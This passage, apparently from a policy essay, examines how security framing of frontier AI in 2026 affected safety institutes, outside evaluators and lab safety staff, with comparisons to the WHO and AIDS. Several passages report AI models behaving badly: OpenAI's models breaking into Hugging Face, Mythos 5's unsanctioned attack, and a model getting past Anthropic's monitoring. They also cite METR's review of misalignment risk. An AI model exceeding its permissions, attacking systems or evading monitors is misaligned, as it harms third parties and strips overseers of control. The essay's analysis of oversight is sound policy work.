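The WHO did better than the labs partly because its member governments needed a body that could monitor outbreaks everywhere, which none of them could do alone. The American government does not need Anthropic in the same way because it has its own hacking experts. The NSA, which now judges when a model is dangerous, ended 2026 looking more like the WHO than any lab does.

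### When the speaker keeps control

Those who warn of a threat keep control of the response if they can carry it out themselves and nobody with power over them is both able and willing to step in. Otherwise, they lose at least some control to someone else.

| Speaker and threat | Could the speaker carry out the response? | Could anyone step in? | Who controlled the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Yes, by withholding its own model | Officials showed little interest | OpenAI |
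| Anthropic on Mythos, April 2026 | Yes, by limiting sales | Officials were alarmed but had not yet acted | Anthropic, until June |
| Hegseth on Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, by refusing to buy from it | Courts could, and one did | Hegseth, in part |
| Security agencies on encryption, 1990s | No, because copies had spread | Judges, and companies lobbying the White House | Programmers and software companies |
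| WHO on SARS, 2003 | Only by giving advice | Governments could ignore it | The WHO and governments together |

OpenAI and Anthropic both had full control over their own models when they issued their warnings, but by 2026 officials had come to believe the danger and had the means to intervene. A lab that convinces officials its own model is dangerous therefore risks losing control of it, because those officials are the people most likely to take over. The atomic scientists learned this after Szilard's 1939 warning helped to create a programme that the army soon ran.

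The government mostly gains the power to stop or delay releases, but it still relies on the labs to train models and repair safeguards. In June, according to Leicht, Anthropic had to show officials how Fable 5's protections worked before they would let the model return. Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits but never carried out the threat.

Labs could keep more of a say if the rules were in place before they raised an alarm. The WHO's authority survived the swine flu controversy because governments had written it into a treaty. Anthropic's position rests on promises to Lutnick and a framework that officials have not published, and future officials could change the terms of both.

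## What happens to safety institutions

Few people outside the labs can check whether a frontier model is dangerous, so officials, customers and journalists rely on government institutes, outside evaluators and the labs' own safety staff. Critics of securitization expect it to damage these groups, because security agencies keep secrets and care mostly about enemies, while others expect it to bring them money and influence. All three came under strain or changed course in 2025 and 2026, but nobody has shown that security framing was the cause. Party politics, small budgets and commercial pressure could explain much of this.

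### Two institutes change their names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety. By mid-2025 both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| New name | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), June 2025 |
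| Added | A criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office | Checks on rivals' models for backdoors and foreign influence; opposing foreign regulation of American technology |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "fairness" as skills expected of research partners |
| Kept | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, dangers from the models themselves | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons |
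| Yearly budget in 2026 | About $80 million | $10 million |

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But ministers had originally asked it to explore every kind of risk, including social harms, and eWeek called the new remit a significant departure. Researchers in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* worried that the government was turning away from safety and toward national security.

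Kyle (2025) answered some of this in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that his department would handle bias through other programmes, such as a competition that funds ways to reduce discrimination. Work on bias therefore continues, but a grant competition can't obtain a frontier model and test it, as the institute does. Kyle also told Onwurah that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute has kept working on danger from the models themselves, for example in its October 2026 inquiry into Mythos 5's unsanctioned attack.

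The AI Now Institute (2025) objected to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory because it saw this as a step towards using frontier models in defence, where their security flaws could endanger the country. Kyle said the laboratory's role was to help assess what models can do in sciences with military uses. Testing whether a model's advice on nerve agents would work requires someone who knows about nerve agents, so the partnership seems reasonable if it is limited to assessment.

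In the United States, the change had at least as much to do with politics as with security. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed safety, responsibility and fairness from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners, and had asked them to work on reducing "ideological bias". Three months later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He then gave the renamed centre tasks that were largely about national security.

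Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive, and MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the institute's core mission under another name. The centre's list of tasks partly supports both readings. It would keep testing models under voluntary agreements but concentrate on "demonstrable risks", a phrase that favours dangers someone has already shown over those that researchers only expect. In 2025 the phrase would have been a poor fit for models that escape their developers' control, but that danger has been easy to demonstrate since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

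### The American centre in 2026

For a while the centre's role seemed to be growing. By early May, according to Fortune (2026), it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and had added Google, Microsoft and xAI to the developers it worked with.

President Trump then left the centre out of his June order on frontier models, as Axios' *AI+ Government* noticed. According to the text in the Federal Register, he told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to design the classified hacking test, and required them only to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST. A week later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House had told the centre to stop publishing its test results.

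Budd (2026), a Republican senator, protested to two White House officials. He praised the NSA's expertise but wanted the centre to work alongside it and to publish as much as possible. He wrote that the centre's public reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe models. This is a fairly good national security argument for openness, because businesses can only act on warnings about foreign products if they can read them.

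The centre soon recovered a role. Leicht describes this as an unlikely return from its deathbed and credits the quality of its staff. By October it had a part in the unpublished framework for testing models before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters also relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar", so the head of the intelligence community now coordinates the government's efforts to keep its lead in AI.

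The centre has also had problems largely unrelated to security. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A new director arrived in April and lost the job within days, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change set out in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

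Some critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that working closer to the president would bring it more attention and money. Nobody has reported an altered finding. The centre hasn't received the extra money, although the bill that Roll Call reported in June would authorize funding for it.

The order to stop publishing is the best American evidence that security framing can harm a safety institution, because it came a week after Trump made testing classified and the *Journal* linked the order to growing national security concerns. But the British institute had by then worked under a security mandate for more than a year, and it published its tests of Mythos soon after Anthropic's announcement. A security mandate therefore doesn't have to stop a testing body from publishing, and much depends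 on whether the people above it want the public to know the results.

### Outside evaluators

In her June essay for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel observed that outside evaluators had begun to lean towards national security work so that they could develop their methods alongside government institutes. She gave no examples or figures, but a later case fits her observation. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with the American centre. The benchmark should help agencies judge how dangerous a model's knowledge of chemistry is, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

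Through such work, evaluators can learn what weapons specialists worry about, and the government can get tests that it lacks the staff to write. But evaluators may come to depend on officials for contracts and clearances, and choose subjects that officials care about. DualChem is mild evidence of such a shift in subject, but Scale published it, which is evidence against growing secrecy.

Evaluators already depended heavily on the labs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators getting access through private contracts, on terms the public rarely sees. Developers can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. The paper grades audits from 1 to 4, with the auditor taking less on trust at each level, and places the best current practice at level 1. At level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.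 The paper accepts that labs have good reasons to keep some details confidential, so it recommends that experts examine those details and publish their conclusions.

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI systems can do and whether they might escape control, assessed this claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). It agreed as a best guess, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

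Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. METR saw these examples, which led it to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples do not seem to have changed METR's overall verdict, but someone who read only the public version would have overestimated one of the main safeguards and had no way to find that out.

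Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold the examples, since describing how a model got past a monitor could help others do the same. But the omission still made the company look better than it should have. The review also shows that an outsider with enough access can correct that kind of impression without publishing the sensitive material. METR's reassurance will not last, because it depends on the limits of models that labs are improving every few months.

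National security work has not pushed evaluators out of this field. Leicht reports that after the Hugging Face incident, the research groups METR and Redwood Research got the job of evaluating what had gone wrong at OpenAI. He thinks many people would have felt much worse about an overconfident intelligence agency doing it.

### Safety staff inside the labs

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

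The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

These accounts are partly compatible. A researcher whose job is to brief an outside evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a genuine policy more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge what happened, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by staff who don't work on safety. Both the researchers and OpenAI have an interest in their own version being believed.

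The dismissals could discourage disclosure whichever side is right. Someone who works with an evaluator and doesn't know why a colleague was fired will probably share less, and METR learned about Anthropic's monitoring only because the company shared unpublished material.

Security framing is a weak explanation for the dismissals. Neither side has mentioned classified information or a government request, and companies guarded their secrets long before anyone compared AI to a weapon. Safety staff had also been complaining about their employers for years. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". If governments classify more of what labs know, such disputes could get much worse, because giving classified material to an evaluator who lacks clearance can be a crime.

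### How security framing could harm or help

People who study safety institutions suggest several ways security framing could weaken or strengthen them. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

| Effect | How it would work | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: classification | Only people with clearance can check the tests | Good. Trump ordered a classified test, and the American centre stopped publishing its reports |
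| Harm: narrower mandates | Testers drop subjects that don't concern security | Good for bias in Britain; the British institute still studies loss of control |
| Harm: lost independence | Testers answer to officials who want a particular result | Partial. Staff have begun reporting to the White House, but nobody has reported a changed finding |
| Harm: a chill on disclosure | Staff fear punishment for sharing what they know | Disputed, and not clearly linked to security |
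| Harm: crowding out | Money and attention leave harms such as discrimination | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| Benefit: money | Legislators pay more for defence than for research | Poor in America, where the centre has $10 million a year |
| Benefit: legal powers | Governments make testing compulsory | None yet in America, where testing rests on voluntary agreements |
| Benefit: priority | Senior officials take the work seriously | Good. Cabinet members and White House advisers now manage it |
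| Benefit: earlier access | Labs show officials their models before release | Some, though the centre was already testing unreleased models |

The budget of Britain's AI Security Institute is weak evidence that a security framing attracts funding. Ministers committed the first £100 million in 2023, when the institute's predecessor was a taskforce concerned with safety, so the generous funding began before the institute had "security" in its name.

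The entry on early access is also easy to overrate, because the centre had tested unreleased models under its own agreements before the June order. The main change is that the NSA now sees them too. The public may even know less than before, because the government is testing more models and publishing less about them.

Classification also tends to reinforce itself, because outsiders can't easily dispute a judgement based on information they can't see. Leicht proposes private evaluators who can test better than the NSA. Brundage and colleagues want such evaluators to have deep access, but labs decide whether to give it.

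*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety institutions can decay without security framing. It draws on studies of accidents in which organizations broke a safety norm, at first suffered no harm, and gradually came to regard the breach as normal. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had recorded damage to the rubber seals on its booster rockets, but each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. On the night before the launch, the people who wanted to stop it had to prove that it was unsafe.

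Barkett and colleagues find the loss of independent oversight most clearly in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, and the agency's managers overruled engineers who raised concerns. After decades of success, collaboration had replaced checking. The researchers see the same danger in AI labs that write, run and enforce their own safety policies. They acknowledge that all their cases are disasters, so the cases can show how oversight is lost but not how often that ends badly.

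This theory explains the troubles of lab safety staff better than security framing does, but it doesn't explain why a government centre with reports to publish stopped publishing them. The two causes can also combine. Barkett and colleagues count US-China rivalry among the pressures that make safety work look like a delay.

### What security did for AIDS

Public health has a longer record of being treated as a security issue. In January 2000 the United Nations Security Council debated AIDS in Africa, the first time it had taken up a health issue. Speakers warned that the disease could weaken armies and destabilise countries. In *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?* (2006), the political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the consequences of treating AIDS as a security issue and saw the choice as a dilemma.

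Elbe saw two main gains from treating AIDS as a security problem. Presidents and finance ministers who had ignored it as a health problem might pay attention and spend more. Governments might also find it easier to set aside drug patents, since trade rules make exceptions for emergencies.

He also saw several dangers. Armies and intelligence agencies might take over work that doctors and patients' groups had been doing, and they have the power to override the rights of people with HIV. Rich countries might help only where the epidemic threatened their own interests. Governments might treat soldiers and officials first, because those people keep the state secure. Security language could also make people with HIV look like a threat again, after activists had spent years persuading the public to accept them as ordinary neighbours and colleagues.

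Spending on AIDS in poor and middle-income countries rose from under $2 billion in 2001 to about $16 billion in 2009. Security arguments deserve only part of the credit. When President George W. Bush announced a $15 billion American programme in 2003, he called it "a work of mercy". Generic manufacturers had also cut the price of treatment from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars, which made it realistic to treat millions of people. In 2001, after a campaign that was mostly about health, trade ministers confirmed that governments could treat an AIDS epidemic as a national emergency and license cheaper drugs.

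The harms are also hard to attribute. Cuba began confining people with HIV to sanatoria in 1986, long before the Security Council's debate, so governments didn't need the language of international security to override patients' rights. The framing Elbe studied can't be blamed for the worst coercion, though his worry may still have some basis.

AI in 2026 resembles his account in some respects. Lutnick's June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the company's models without a licence, which treated them as a threat because of who they were. The American government also gave its own agencies first access to new models.

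The biggest difference between AIDS and AI is who received the resources. Security talk helped get leaders' attention for AIDS, but civilian health agencies, charities and clinics did most of the work and published what they learned about treatment. In the United States, AI got the attention of the Treasury secretary and the president, and the NSA and the White House gained most of the new authority, while the civilian testing centre kept its $10 million and stopped publishing its reports. Britain's institute is closer to the AIDS pattern. It works with defence scientists and spies, but it has a substantial budget and still publishes much of what it finds.
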